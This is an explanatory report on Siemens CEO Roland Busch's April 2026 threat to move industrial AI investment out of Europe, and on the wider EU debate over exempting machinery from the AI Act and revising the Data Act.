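# Siemens CEO Roland Busch's April 2026 threat to move industrial AI investment from Europe to the United States and China

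## What Busch said in Hannover, and the investment and laws he meant

Siemens is a technology company based in Munich that makes factory controls, industrial software, trains, and equipment for buildings and power grids. On 20 April 2026 its chief executive, Roland Busch, gave Bloomberg an interview at the Hannover Messe, an industrial trade fair. According to Bloomberg, he said that most of a €1 billion ($1.2 billion) investment in industrial AI would go to the United States because of European regulation, and that Siemens would put the United States and China first unless the European Union changed its rules. Industrial AI here means AI that helps to design, build, run or maintain machines, factories, grids, buildings and transport, rather than consumer applications such as chatbots.

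Busch named two EU laws. The AI Act sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose, and the Data Act governs who may access and use data from connected products. His critics and allies disagree about whether EU law treats machine data like personal data, how much industrial AI the AI Act burdened, and whether regulation determines where Siemens invests.

### The interview

The Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted Bloomberg's article as *Siemens warns EU over restrictive rules*. It contains two statements about where the investment will go. The first is a forecast that most of the €1 billion "will be directed to the United States due to Europe's regulatory burden". The second is a warning that Siemens will give priority to the United States and China in its AI investments if the EU does not adapt its "restrictive regulations". Both are Bloomberg's paraphrase, so the article doesn't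 show whether Busch himself said "will" or "could", or whether "most" was his word.

Busch's forecast does not quite match his warning. He forecast, without conditions, that most of the money would go to the United States, but his warning also included China and left the EU the option of keeping the investment by amending its laws. If most of the money will go to America whatever Brussels does, amending the laws cannot win it back. But Busch's forecast may have assumed that the laws would stay as they were, which would make it nearly the same as the warning. Bloomberg's text is compatible with either reading.

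Bloomberg directly quoted only part of what it reported Busch saying. He said the AI Act and the Data Act "miss the mark" and called it "complete nonsense to treat industrial and machine data the same way as personal data". He also said he could not explain to his shareholders why he was "investing money in an environment where I'm being held back". In these quotations, Busch complains about the laws and gives a motive for moving investment, but he doesn't specify a sum, a country or a condition.

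Four weeks earlier, Busch had told the Financial Times that Siemens was already giving investment priority to the United States and China, according to The Times of India's *CEO of Europe's largest engineering company warns European Commission on AI regulation*. "We do invest also in Germany, but in a second wave," he said. MEXC's *Prioritizing tech sovereignty can hurt Europe in the AI race* (2026) inferred from his remarks that most of the €1 billion would probably go to those two countries. In April, Busch presented this priority as something that would follow if Brussels did nothing, but in March he had described it as current practice. He also complained about regulation in the March interview, but The Times of India did not report that he gave it as the reason for the order of investment.

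### How other outlets reworded it

Bloomberg's headline was stronger than its article, which contains no threat to skip Europe. Siemens could put the United States and China first and still spend money in Europe. Reuters' *Siemens threatens to skip Europe for AI spending due to rules*, a short media alert, repeated the headline with a note that Reuters had not verified the story.

Some outlets made Busch's warning stronger than Bloomberg had reported it, and others made it weaker. On the morning of 21 April, the German stock-market service Boerse Global wrote of a "billion-euro ultimatum" in *Siemens Showcases AI Ambitions Amid Regulatory Standoff* (2026), although Bloomberg had reported no deadline. By that evening, the same service had softened its wording, writing in *Siemens Deploys Autonomous AI Agent as CEO Sounds Alarm Over EU Rules* (2026) that EU rules "could force" the investment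 out of Europe. Techzine's *Siemens warns EU regulations are slowing down AI investments* changed "most" of the money to "a substantial portion" and said only that Siemens "risks" shifting its spending. In *Can Europe keep its industrial champions in the AI era?*, Markeviciute (2026) left out both the forecast and the condition, and wrote only that Busch thinks investing in China and the United States is "more logical". The technology news site DIGIT kept the forecast and the warning separate, as Bloomberg had.

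The most misleading change was the addition of quotation marks. Henrik Bork, a consultant on China writing for All About Industries, softened the forecast to "could" but printed the conditional warning as a direct quotation from Busch. He also put the whole sentence about the two laws in quotation marks, though Bloomberg had quoted only the words "miss the mark". Later in the same article he called the episode a "threat to shift its billion-euro investment to the USA". By the end of August, some coverage had dropped the condition. Dobler (2026), in *KI-Regulierung*, told German readers in the present tense that Busch was steering investment to the United States, and asked in his headline why.

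### Two complaints about two kinds of law

Busch made two independent objections. The first was that the EU treats industrial AI like consumer applications, and so adds a layer of oversight in sectors that already have their own safety rules. If this objection is valid, it applies even to AI systems that use no sensitive data.

His other objection, the "complete nonsense" remark, concerns data. Machine data are what a machine or other connected product generates in use, such as temperatures, vibrations, cycle times and error codes. Personal data are information about an identified or identifiable person, and the EU protects them through a separate law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Whether EU law treats the two the same is a legal question that does not depend on how strictly the AI Act regulates factory software.

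In March, in the interview that The Times of India reported, Busch had put the point about data differently. He asked why the way two companies share data should be regulated if they have a contract on it. That objection applies to any law on data sharing between businesses and doesn't depend on a comparison with personal data. Siemens's written position is closer to this argument. In a paper on the Commission's reform proposals, dated 22 June 2026, Siemens (2026) asked for better protection of trade secrets and for an exemption of industrial online software from the Data Act's rules on switching providers. Siemens contends in the paper that the Data Act "cripples" industrial AI in Europe by eroding manufacturers' ability to innovate and to develop digital business models.

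According to Business Today's *Siemens And SAP Chiefs Slam EU AI Laws For Hampering Innovation* (2025), Busch had criticized the AI Act months before Hannover, telling the German newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung in July 2025 that it was "one of the key reasons why Europe is falling behind". He also singled out the Data Act.

### What Siemens sells as industrial AI

In the financial year ending 30 September 2025, Siemens (2025) reported revenue of €78.9 billion, net income of €10.4 billion and about 318,000 employees. It was the most valuable company on the German stock exchange at the time of the interview. Its digital business, mostly software and related services, brought in €9.4 billion of that revenue, and the company wants to double that figure by 2030.

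In *Siemens enters next stage of growth with its ONE Tech Company program*, a speech to investors, Busch (2025) counted 38 AI offerings. One of his examples was software that finds the best production path for a machine tool. It depends on data pooled by an alliance of seven companies in the machine tool industry, which partly explains why a maker of factory equipment cares so much about data law. He also described an assistant for factory staff, developed with Microsoft, and an "Industrial Foundation Model" still in development, a general-purpose model that Siemens plans to train on engineering data. In Siemens's preview of the Hannover fair, he called the whole an "industrial AI operating system" that covers design, production and operation.

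Siemens launched its newest product, the Eigen Engineering Agent, at the fair on the day of the interview (Siemens, 2026). The agent does work that automation engineers otherwise do by hand, much of it programming PLCs (programmable logic controllers), the small rugged computers that switch motors, valves and conveyors on a production line. An engineer gives the agent a task in TIA Portal, the program in which customers set up Siemens automation equipment. The agent reads the existing project, writes the control code, configures the devices, tests the result against preset benchmarks, and revises it until it meets them. An ordinary AI assistant would suggest code and leave the rest to the engineer.

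Siemens said the agent works two to five times as fast as manual work, raises engineering efficiency by 50 percent and improves "solution quality" by up to 80 percent. Siemens did not explain in its launch announcement how it measured quality, which tasks it chose, or how work done at least twice as fast amounts to a 50 percent gain in efficiency. More than 100 companies in 19 countries had tried the agent, including ANDRITZ Metals in Austria, CASMT in China and Prism Systems in the United States. The product went on sale immediately to the more than 600,000 users of TIA Portal.

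### The €1 billion

Siemens described the agent as part of its "€1 billion investment in industrial AI". It had announced that investment on 13 November 2025, when it presented its annual results and a new growth strategy. Siemens promised to invest "more than €1 billion to scale its AI offerings" over the next three years. Busch gave the same sum and period that day, but described the purpose slightly more broadly, as AI "capabilities and offerings".

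None of the three texts, the November announcement, Busch's speech and the April 2026 launch announcement, divides the money by region. Both November texts discuss regions under a separate heading and for the company as a whole. They name the United States, China and India as focus countries because Siemens expected its markets there to grow by about 6 percent, nearly 4 percent and more than 7 percent a year, respectively. The company said it "will keep investing" in Europe, "and especially Germany". Seattle was the only place Busch connected specifically with AI development. A manager hired from Amazon's cloud business was expanding a development centre there that was linked to Siemens experts around the world.

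Busch's interviews are therefore the only source for the American share of the billion. No published budget confirms it, and the word "most" could mean anything from just over half to nearly all. Bork wrote in All About Industries that Siemens had announced the billion "at home", but the November documents support neither that claim nor an American majority.

It is also unclear how much of the €1 billion is new, because Siemens did not say in either November text whether any of it comes from the existing research and development budget. If some of the money pays for existing teams, sending "most" of it to the United States could mean moving work out of Europe, or little more than counting work that Siemens already does in America.

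### The laws on the day of the interview

**The AI Act**, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bans a few uses of AI and puts its heaviest requirements on listed categories of high-risk systems. These include software that screens job applicants and AI used as a safety component in certain products, where its failure would endanger people or property. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its data, document it, make human oversight possible and ensure that it works robustly. The provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a check before sale by the manufacturer or an independent body. The Act had been in force since August 2024, but on 20 April 2026 the high-risk requirements did not yet apply. They were due in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and in August 2027 for AI in products such as machinery, so Busch was objecting to duties that Siemens had to prepare for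 but did not yet have to meet.

**The Data Act**, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, had applied since September 2025. It distinguishes between the user of a connected product, who owns, rents or leases it, and the data holder, the company that controls the product's data and is often its manufacturer. A factory that buys a networked milling machine can demand the data the machine generates and can have the manufacturer send it to another firm, such as an independent repair service. The manufacturer needs a contract with the factory to use the machine's non-personal data itself. The Act also makes it easier for customers to change cloud providers.

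**The Machinery Regulation**, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, is the EU's safety law for machines, including some that learn or act autonomously. It is the best example of the sector rules that Busch said the AI Act duplicates. Bloomberg's article, as reprinted in The Star, described equipment makers as "already required to comply" with it, but its main obligations do not start until January 2027. In April 2026, manufacturers were still working under its predecessor, the 2006 Machinery Directive.

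**The Commission's proposals of November 2025**, known as the Digital Omnibus, would have loosened several of these laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed to delay the rules on high-risk AI by up to 16 months, simplify the reporting of cybersecurity incidents, and relax data protection law so that companies could train AI models more easily. It also proposed merging other data laws into the Data Act, as Markeviciute noted. The proposals were still under negotiation on the day of the interview, and the part on AI became law in altered form in July 2026. The day before the interview, German Chancellor Friedrich Merz had called at the fair for industrial AI to be freed from the EU's rules. Bloomberg paraphrased Busch as saying that the Commission's changes were too limited to ease the burden materially. The delay would have given Siemens more time to meet the high-risk requirements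 but would not have exempted any of its products.

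## The case for easing the rules: Siemens, the German government and their allies

Like Busch, the German government and the country's main industry associations thought the Commission's changes were too limited and wanted lighter AI rules for industry, although they disagreed about how much lighter. Busch and these allies made four separate arguments, and a reader can accept one without the others. For example, someone who thinks the talk of shareholders is a bluff may still agree that a machine doesn't need to be covered by two safety laws.

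### Two safety laws for one machine

Suppose a manufacturer sells a metal press with an AI camera system that stops the press when it detects a hand inside. EU machinery law already requires the manufacturer to work out what happens if the camera misses the hand, reduce that risk, and show before sale that the press is safe. The AI Act, as it stood in April 2026, would have added its own requirements for the same camera from August 2027, covering risk management, documentation and conformity assessment. Supporters of easing the rules argue that if the machinery law works, the extra work costs money and prevents no injuries. VDMA, the association of German machine builders, made this case in a statement reproduced in PlasticPortal's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*. It argued that legislators could simplify the rules "without creating regulatory loopholes" because the law already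 strictly regulates machine safety, including in machines that use AI.

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A, which then included machinery, but apply to products under Section B only through the product law itself. ZVEI, the association of the electrical and digital industry, argued in its *Q&A zur industriellen KI und Merger im AI Omnibus* (2026) for merging Section A into Section B, so that a manufacturer would have to satisfy only one law.

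ZVEI cited a Commission estimate that the AI Act adds €23,850 to €40,400 in costs when a company can use existing systems, such as those for risk management. ZVEI expected the real cost to be higher. Sums of that size matter to a small machine builder but hardly to Siemens. Even if each of Siemens's 38 AI offerings cost an additional €40,400, the total would be about €1.5 million, against annual revenue of €78.9 billion.

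Delay could hurt Siemens more, because some products need approval from an independent testing body before sale and these bodies have limited capacity. Germany's federal government (Bundesregierung, 2026) wanted conformity assessments to follow each sector's existing procedures, partly to prevent bottlenecks at the testing bodies.

### Laws slower than the technology

Busch made his second argument most fully in August 2026, in an interview with Welt am Sonntag and other European newspapers. According to trend's *Siemens-Chef warnt vor zu viel Regulierung bei KI* (2026), he estimated that the EU needs perhaps two years to pass a law such as the AI Act or the Data Act, during which AI models may have advanced six or eight times. He complained that "we always lag behind" ("Wir hinken stets hinterher") and said that by the time the law takes effect, the technology has often moved in a different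 direction.

His figure of two years was too low for the AI Act, which took three years to negotiate, according to heise online's *Chancellor Merz*. Merz had made a similar argument in April, saying that the EU planned its rules many years ago without any idea how widely people would use AI.

The speed of technological change is a good argument against detailed rules for particular technologies, but it also counts against the machinery law that Busch's allies prefer, since the EU took 17 years to replace its Machinery Directive. A supporter could reply that machinery law ages well because it sets goals, such as preventing crushing injuries, and leaves the technical detail to standards that engineers can revise, but the AI Act relies on standards too, and they were late. A draft of the amending law in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave that delay as one reason compliance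 was taking more effort than expected. The argument from speed also applies to chatbots, which change just as fast, so anyone who accepts it has a reason to loosen the rules for them as well as for industry.

### Answering to shareholders

Busch told Bloomberg that he could not explain to his shareholders why he was investing where he was "being held back". This was a threat, but it also described part of a chief executive's job. He invests shareholders' money, so if an AI product reaches paying customers sooner in one country than in another, he needs a reason to invest in the slower one. The argument can hold even if the EU's rules are good, because it requires only that they lower the return on money spent under them.

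In a March speech to the Bundestag, *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, Dr. Karsten Wildberger*, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger (2026), described meeting a founder from Munich whose AI makes production processes up to 20 percent more efficient. He said her first customer was an American company because the legal framework in the United States was faster and implementation simpler. This is weak evidence, because it is one founder's first sale, retold by a minister who wanted the rules changed. The AI Act's high-risk requirements did not yet apply when she made the sale, and the sale does not show where her company chose to do its research.

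Busch was also promoting investment in Germany. On the day of the Bloomberg interview, Merz (2026), in *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz*, thanked him by name as the representative of those who founded "Made for Germany", an initiative through which well over 100 companies had pledged to invest more than €800 billion in the country. The pledges cover far more than AI, so they do not contradict what Busch said about his €1 billion. But these companies had shareholders too, and evidently thought they could justify investing large sums in Germany under the existing rules.

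### Europe's best chance in AI

The fourth argument is that industrial AI is the part of the field Europe can still win, which is why supporters treat the matter as urgent. Wildberger (2026) said at the Hannover fair that the great technology waves of recent years, including software, chips, cloud computing and AI, had passed Germany by and created their value elsewhere.

Busch explained his reasoning in a 23 November 2026 interview with the German news agency dpa, published in Ostfriesen-Zeitung as *Siemens-Chef zum KI-Wettkampf*. He called industrial AI "our chance of the century". In his view, it requires data, deep knowledge of a particular industry, and the skill to make a technology that can give different answers to the same input perform predictably in a factory. German companies know the hardware and have the data and the knowledge, he said, and if they succeed, Europe can begin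 to reduce its other dependencies. He added that this would not need an enormous amount of public money, because companies would do the development themselves. If he is right, strict rules for industrial AI hold Europe back in a field where it has an advantage, and relaxing them would cost taxpayers little.

The claim about data is the oldest part of the argument. In Bloomberg's *Siemens CEO Says Germany Has Big Industrial Data Set for AI Push* (2025), Busch said German companies of every size were "sitting on a massive amount of data" from their buildings, factories and engineering. In *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz beim Verband der Elektro- und Digitalindustrie*, Merz (2026) said Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told him that Germans did not know the potential of their medium-sized companies' data and only had to use it better together.

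Changing the law would remove only part of the obstacle to pooling industrial data, because thousands of separate companies hold the data and many would rather not share them. All About Industries rated this reluctance as serious an obstacle for Siemens as EU regulation. It reported that Busch had met it in China too, where some partners hesitated to hand over real factory data for training.

### Busch's demands from July 2025 to November 2026

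In July 2025, Busch and Christian Klein, chief executive of the German software company SAP, gave a joint interview to the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung. Both wanted the EU to revise the AI Act, and Busch called the Data Act "toxic", according to Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP*. Klein was more cautious than Busch and warned against copying the United States.

Shortly before, 46 European chief executives had asked for a two-year delay of the AI Act. The signatories included ASML, a Dutch company that builds chipmaking machines. Busch thought a delay did not go far enough, according to Board Stewardship's *EU AI Law Needs Revision, Say Siemens & SAP CEOs*. His April 2026 dismissal of the Commission's proposals was consistent with this view, which he had expressed nine months earlier, before the Commission published them.

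At a Siemens summit in Beijing in late March 2026, Busch said that Siemens wanted data to flow across borders and that the Chinese government had "at least allowed the possibility" for industrial and machine data. China restricts data exports but makes exceptions for companies like Siemens, All About Industries explained. Busch was therefore praising an exception for machine data within a strict regime, not a lack of regulation. A few weeks later in Hannover, he complained that the EU failed to distinguish machine data from other data.

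By the time of the August interview, the EU had enacted the machinery exemption, which moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The report in trend begins with Busch demanding faster approval of new AI technologies, but the complaint it quotes is about how long the EU takes to pass laws. The report contains no request for a particular amendment and no mention of moving investment. Busch did oppose broad EU tariffs on China, warning that protecting uncompetitive companies would backfire.

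In November Busch told dpa that overregulation was "still the biggest obstacle", especially at the European level, but his demands had changed. Asked what was holding Germany back and what would help, he mentioned neither the AI Act nor the United States as a better place to invest. He asked for a "fundamental correction" on data, so that manufacturers could use the data from their products and the law would protect trade secrets effectively. Siemens had already asked for better protection of trade secrets in its June paper. Busch no longer compared machine data with personal data. He now complained about the division of rights between a machine's maker and its owner, whose agreement the maker needs under the Data Act to use the data.

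He also said in that interview that German companies would build industrial AI with the data "they have anyway", which seems to conflict with asking for a change in the law. The two statements are consistent if he meant that companies can already use data from their own factories but want more freedom to use data from machines they have sold.

Busch had added the single market to his list. He said a company launching a technology or platform in Europe must comply with different laws in 27 countries. He saw a "glimmer of hope" in enhanced cooperation, an EU procedure that lets nine or more member states adopt common rules without waiting for the rest. He wanted the German government to reform the labour and energy markets, speed up procedures, advance digitalization and improve training. He no longer listed the AI Act, possibly because of the machinery exemption, although he did not give that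 reason.

### Merz's promise and Germany's written position

Merz backed Busch's position before Busch spoke to Bloomberg. Opening the fair on the evening of 19 April, he promised to push for lighter EU rules on AI and, "where possible, to exempt industrial AI" from a regulatory straitjacket (*Germany's Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation*, Rinke and Burger, 2026, their translation). He expected AI to raise productivity and cut costs in industry.

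Busch had objected to treating machine data like personal data, but Merz went further and was willing to loosen the law on personal data itself. He told the "Made for Germany" companies the next day that his government was open to changing the GDPR or other laws if companies needed that to use their data. In May he told ZVEI that Germany should talk more about data security and less about data protection.

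The government's written position was more cautious than the chancellor's speech. On 21 April, the day after the Bloomberg interview, the government answered a resolution of the Bundesrat, the chamber of Germany's state governments. It wrote that it wanted to prevent double regulation in heavily regulated industries without reducing the AI Act's level of protection. It did not ask in that reply for industrial AI to be removed from the Act entirely. It also asked the Commission to make clear that simple statistical models, such as linear regression, do not count as AI under the Act. This would spare companies the high-risk requirements for software that engineers have long used.

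Germany had sent Brussels a longer list of proposed changes in October 2025. According to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*, it proposed delaying the high-risk rules by one year, adding exemptions for research and for small and medium-sized companies, and deleting the separate assessment of a system's effects on fundamental rights. It also wanted to delete entire parts of the Data Act, so Berlin's position on data law was close to Siemens's six months before Busch's threat.

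The Social Democrats, Merz's coalition partners, urged German members of the European Parliament to oppose his changes for industrial AI, according to CADE's *German coalition split emerges over proposed changes to EU AI rules*. Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules* reports that nine other countries, including France, Italy, Spain and Poland, joined Germany in a more modest request for the EU to clarify how the AI Act overlaps with machinery law and set more realistic deadlines. Joining that request does not necessarily mean they support exempting machines.

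### How far the associations wanted to go

ZVEI made one of the broadest demands. It asked the EU to remove every product already under European product law from the AI Act's scope, including medical devices and toys as well as machines. The request appears in *Rahmenbedingungen für Industrial AI verbessern* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register.

BDI, the federation of German industry, asked for much the same in July 2025, within days of the interview with Busch and Klein. *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook*, its paper, called for excluding Annex I and regulating industrial AI sector by sector. Unlike Busch, BDI also saw value in delay and wanted at least 24 more months, with deadlines tied to the completion of the technical standards. It was closer to him on data, complaining in *Omnibus for the digital acquis* that the Commission's proposed changes to the Data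 Act "still miss industrial needs" or ignored them.

The associations had other complaints in Hannover, some of them larger. BDI's president, Peter Leibinger, said Germany's costs were too high for it to compete as a business location. ZVEI's president, Gunther Kegel, wanted lower taxes, a leaner welfare state and a more flexible labour market.

VDMA had the narrowest aim and differed most from Siemens. It wanted the Machinery Regulation moved to Section B, but warned in a position paper during the negotiations that a complicated compromise might confuse companies more than it helped them. If legislators could not agree on a real simplification, VDMA preferred to keep the original AI Act. Busch had asked for changes to both laws and never suggested that the existing AI Act might be the better option.

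VDMA also supports the purpose of the AI Act. In its lobby register entry, *AI Act* (2026), VDMA endorses uniform AI rules across the EU because they keep member states from splitting the market with national ones. Busch raised the same concern in November when he complained about 27 different sets of laws. The AI Act and the Data Act are EU regulations, which apply directly in all 27 countries, so they are closer to the single market he asked for than national laws would be. If the EU removed common rules without replacing them, member states could write their own.

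## The case for keeping industrial AI under the common rules: member states, unions and rights groups

In late March 2026 the European Parliament voted to move every product law in Section A of Annex I to Section B, where the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The vote covered machinery, toys and medical devices, and most of the opposition to exempting industrial AI was directed at that vote. Some opponents had published their objections before Busch spoke in Hannover. The consumer groups and unions that wrote to legislators in early May did not mention Busch or Siemens. They answered his complaint about overlapping rules, because supporters of Parliament's position made the same complaint, but they did not address what he said about data.

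### Governments that wanted one law for every sector

On 17 April, three days before the Bloomberg interview, the secretariat of the Council of the European Union sent member states a negotiating note, *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), which recorded "no support in the Council" for Parliament's plan. The secretariat expected the plan to exempt the affected sectors from most of the high-risk rules "in the foreseeable future", because under Section B those rules must first be written into each product law. Supervision would then differ between sectors, and companies would be less certain which rules applied to them.

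"No support" may have been too strong. Agence Europe's *EU27 define their 'red lines' for negotiations with European Parliament*, based on a working document, attributed the strong opposition to "several countries". By the end of April, Germany openly disagreed with them. In IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the industry association DigitalEurope, praised both Parliament and Germany for pushing for simplification.

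Denmark, Slovenia and Spain explained their objections in a joint paper, *Simplification Without Deregulation*. They pointed out that the two sections of Annex I rely on different kinds of supervision. Under Section A, the manufacturer carries full legal responsibility and shows that its product meets common standards, and assessment bodies check compliance. Section B was built for fields such as civil aviation, where a public authority typically authorises a product before it can be sold. Moving machinery to Section B would therefore remove the AI Act's duties without putting an aviation-style authority in their place. The three governments listed quality management, registration in an EU database, incident reporting and monitoring after sale among the duties that would lapse.

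ZVEI gave the industry's most direct reply in *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus* (2026), saying that the requirements would remain and only the route to them would change. Section B already includes one law of the Section A type, on marine equipment, and ZVEI said the arrangement works for cars and aircraft. But its assurance holds only once the EU has rewritten the product laws, as ZVEI partly conceded. It wrote that the real issue was whether the existing system was any better, since most of the AI Act's technical standards were missing and too few testing bodies were ready.

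The lack of finished AI standards supports ZVEI's case less than it appears to. Europe's standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, were writing general AI standards that companies in any sector could use. Denmark, Slovenia and Spain argued that if each sector got its own AI requirements, each would also need its own standards, and the work would have to start again. The EU had justified the Omnibus partly by the lateness of the general standards, so sector-specific requirements would add to the delay the Omnibus was meant to address.

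The three governments also opposed a second proposal, under which a company would count as meeting an AI Act requirement if its sector's law had "the same objectives". Two laws can share the goal of safe products but set very different requirements. The governments warned that companies would look for the least demanding route, which would undermine a level playing field.

To show how far two such laws can diverge, the three governments compared the quality management rules in the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act requires a provider to control its data throughout their life, whereas the machinery rules specify nothing about data. The AI Act requires procedures for reporting serious incidents, while machinery law requires the manufacturer to take corrective action. The machinery rules also concern how a company manufactures a product, which reveals little about how it developed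 the software inside. But the comparison supports less than they claimed, because their table has no entry for human oversight or adversarial attacks (deliberate attempts to fool or corrupt an AI system), both of which they said they had compared.

They accepted that there might be some duplication and proposed to remove it within the AI Act. A company would make one application and go through one assessment for both laws. The Commission and the sector authorities would publish joint guidelines, and new "bridge" standards would set out when a product must meet AI Act requirements as well as its sector's own. Spain was also among the ten countries that, as Digital Watch reported, had asked the EU to clarify the overlap with machinery law. It evidently thought the boundary could be made clearer while machines stayed under the Act.

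Danish industry disagreed with its government. Dansk Industri, the country's main business federation, makes the same complaint about double regulation as the German associations.

The Council's offer to Parliament met some of industry's demands. It would have let the Commission limit the AI Act's application where a sector's law already contained similar AI requirements, and it narrowed the definition of a safety component so that fewer systems would count as high-risk. The secretariat then asked governments which of four options they could accept. The last included moving some laws, "for example the Machinery Regulation", to Section B. The machinery exemption that the two sides agreed in May was therefore already under discussion before Busch gave his interview. But on 23 April, Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that governments had rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial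 AI and were deliberately heading for a conflict with Parliament.

### People who work beside the machines

On 6 May, the day before the final deal, industriAll Europe, a federation of unions representing seven million workers in mining, manufacturing and energy, wrote to Arba Kokalari, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators. In the letter, *Urgent concerns regarding the Digital AI Omnibus* (2026), the federation called it a "mistaken assumption" that product safety law alone can deal with the risks of AI. The exemption would cover the parts of a machine meant to protect people, and Parliament's broader version would also have covered AI in protective equipment that workers wear.

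The press with the camera illustrates the unions' concern. If the manufacturer trained the camera system only on pictures of bare hands, the system may pass every test with bare hands and then miss a gloved one. An inspector looking for a worn cable or a jammed guard would find nothing wrong, because the fault lies in the choice of training pictures. The AI Act requires the provider to check those data.

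*Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, an article by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) in Social Europe, describes a hypothetical forklift that uses AI to brake before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system fails to recognise a person, and the driver stops the truck just in time. The system kept no record, so nobody can establish afterwards whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. The example is not evidence of how often such failures happen, but it explains why a union would care about documentation, which manufacturers tend to describe as paperwork.

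Machine builders can answer that machinery law already requires them to consider what happens if the camera fails to detect the hand, whatever the reason. That is a fair point about the law's goal, but the AI Act is more specific than machinery law about how thoroughly anyone must examine the training data.

industriAll Europe also disputed that the Act forced companies to do everything twice, since it lets them build the AI requirements into the conformity assessment they already carry out under their sector's law. ZVEI replied that this merges the procedures and leaves the overlapping requirements in place. It added that companies often cannot use the combined procedure at all, because many testing bodies do not yet have approval to work under the AI Act. The second problem should shrink as more bodies gain approval. The first matters only where the two laws really ask for the same thing,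 and on training data, at least, they do not.

The federation ended its letter by asking whether the final law would contain a binding guarantee that the transfer would not reduce workers' protection, whether the Commission had assessed the effects on safety at work, and what evidence showed that the existing rules were a disproportionate burden on machine builders. If ZVEI was right that protection would stay the same, manufacturers had little to lose from the guarantee. As for the burden, ZVEI estimated that the two-track system would cost €30 billion over five years, and Bonefeld-Dahl spoke of up to €31 billion in unnecessary costs. But ZVEI did not say how much of its total would fall on machinery, which the unions had asked about.

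After the deal, industriAll Europe described it as one of a series of concessions to manufacturers. It said that during the 2023 negotiations on the Machinery Regulation, legislators had cut the categories of machine that need an independent check from 25 to six. This also affected the AI Act's reach, because the Act treats AI in a product as high-risk only if the product needs such a check. The shorter list meant that fewer machines had the Act's protection before the deal, and that fewer manufacturers faced the double regulation they were complaining about.

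ETUC's article also comes closest to answering Busch's argument that law is too slow for AI, although it attributes the argument to industry in general. ETUC wrote that, for unions, rapid change makes regulation more important, and the answer is to build ways of updating the law quickly. ZVEI, on the other side of the debate, had also valued speed. It liked the sector route partly because the Commission can adopt delegated acts (detailed rules made under a power granted in a law) faster than legislators can pass a new law.

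### Harm that a safety law does not look for

The broadest coalition formed on 8 April, when 32 organisations, among them consumer groups, doctors, hospitals and digital rights groups, signed the *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) from HOPE, the European Hospital and Healthcare Federation. They argued that legislators would have to amend about a dozen laws to put back the AI requirements they had just removed, which would work against the goal of simplification. Their main examples were medical devices and toys. The EU's new toy safety law relies on the AI Act to deal with AI in toys. These are good reasons against Parliament's full plan, but they have little bearing on factory robots.

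By 5 May the negotiators were considering narrower changes, and four of the signatories wrote again. The *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC and its co-signatories, rejected any change to Annex I, "however limited". It said there was "no duplication to streamline" because the sector laws offered nothing equivalent to the AI Act. The Commission, however, said in a statement reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Adoption of the legislative act* (2026) that avoiding unnecessary duplication was essential for legal certainty and competitiveness, though it expected to identify the concrete overlaps case by case.

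European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, accepted in *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) that machinery law may deal with physical safety, but objected that the law was not designed to protect fundamental rights. Even when a machine is physically safe, AI built into it can set the pace of work, assign tasks and monitor workers. industriAll Europe similarly fears that humanoid robots could increase surveillance and leave workers with less say over their jobs.

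The AI Act lists employment separately as a high-risk area, and the machinery exemption does not change that list. This is the best answer to EDRi, because software that evaluates workers may remain high-risk even when it runs inside a machine. EDRi's concern is that a company will describe such software as quality control or optimisation, making its effect on workers harder to detect. How much protection remains depends on whether the authorities check what the software does rather than rely on the company's description.

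EDRi also objected to the timing. In EDRi's *Open Letter* (2026) of 15 April, 41 organisations and experts asked the EU to reject the whole Omnibus. After the deal, EDRi argued that if legislators reopen a law before it applies, powerful companies will treat the years of preparation as a second chance to weaken it. Busch's campaign fits that description, since he was calling for a revision in July 2025, two years before the requirements for AI in machinery were due. A manufacturer could reply that the right time to correct a law is before companies have spent money complying with it. That reply would be stronger if the EU had first studied the costs and benefits of the change, but EDRi and BEUC both complained that it had not done a proper impact assessment.

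KAN, a German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standards work, thought the missing standards could justify postponing the technical requirements for high-risk systems (KAN, 2026). It did not think they justified postponing the rules on which systems count as high-risk, or the duties of the companies that supply and use those systems.

The German Social Democrats also objected in a letter to members of the European Parliament. According to CADE, they argued that exempting particular sectors could create inconsistencies and reduce protection, above all for consumers.

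### Testing bodies, which are paid to check

Three of the April letter's 32 signatories were the German TÜV association, TÜV AI.Lab and the TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies. Their members earn money from conformity assessments. TÜV-Verband's *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, lists the association's lobbying on the Omnibus as work on behalf of testing bodies. ZVEI promises that the sector route would let more manufacturers assess their own products, which would save them fees they would otherwise pay to companies like these.

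Anyone can nonetheless check the testing bodies' finding against the legal texts. TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) examined twelve EU product laws and found no AI-specific requirements in eleven of them. The exception was the machinery law, which covered only certain aspects. This is strong evidence against Parliament's original plan but weaker evidence against the exemption that Busch's allies eventually got, because machinery is the one sector whose own law had begun to deal with AI.

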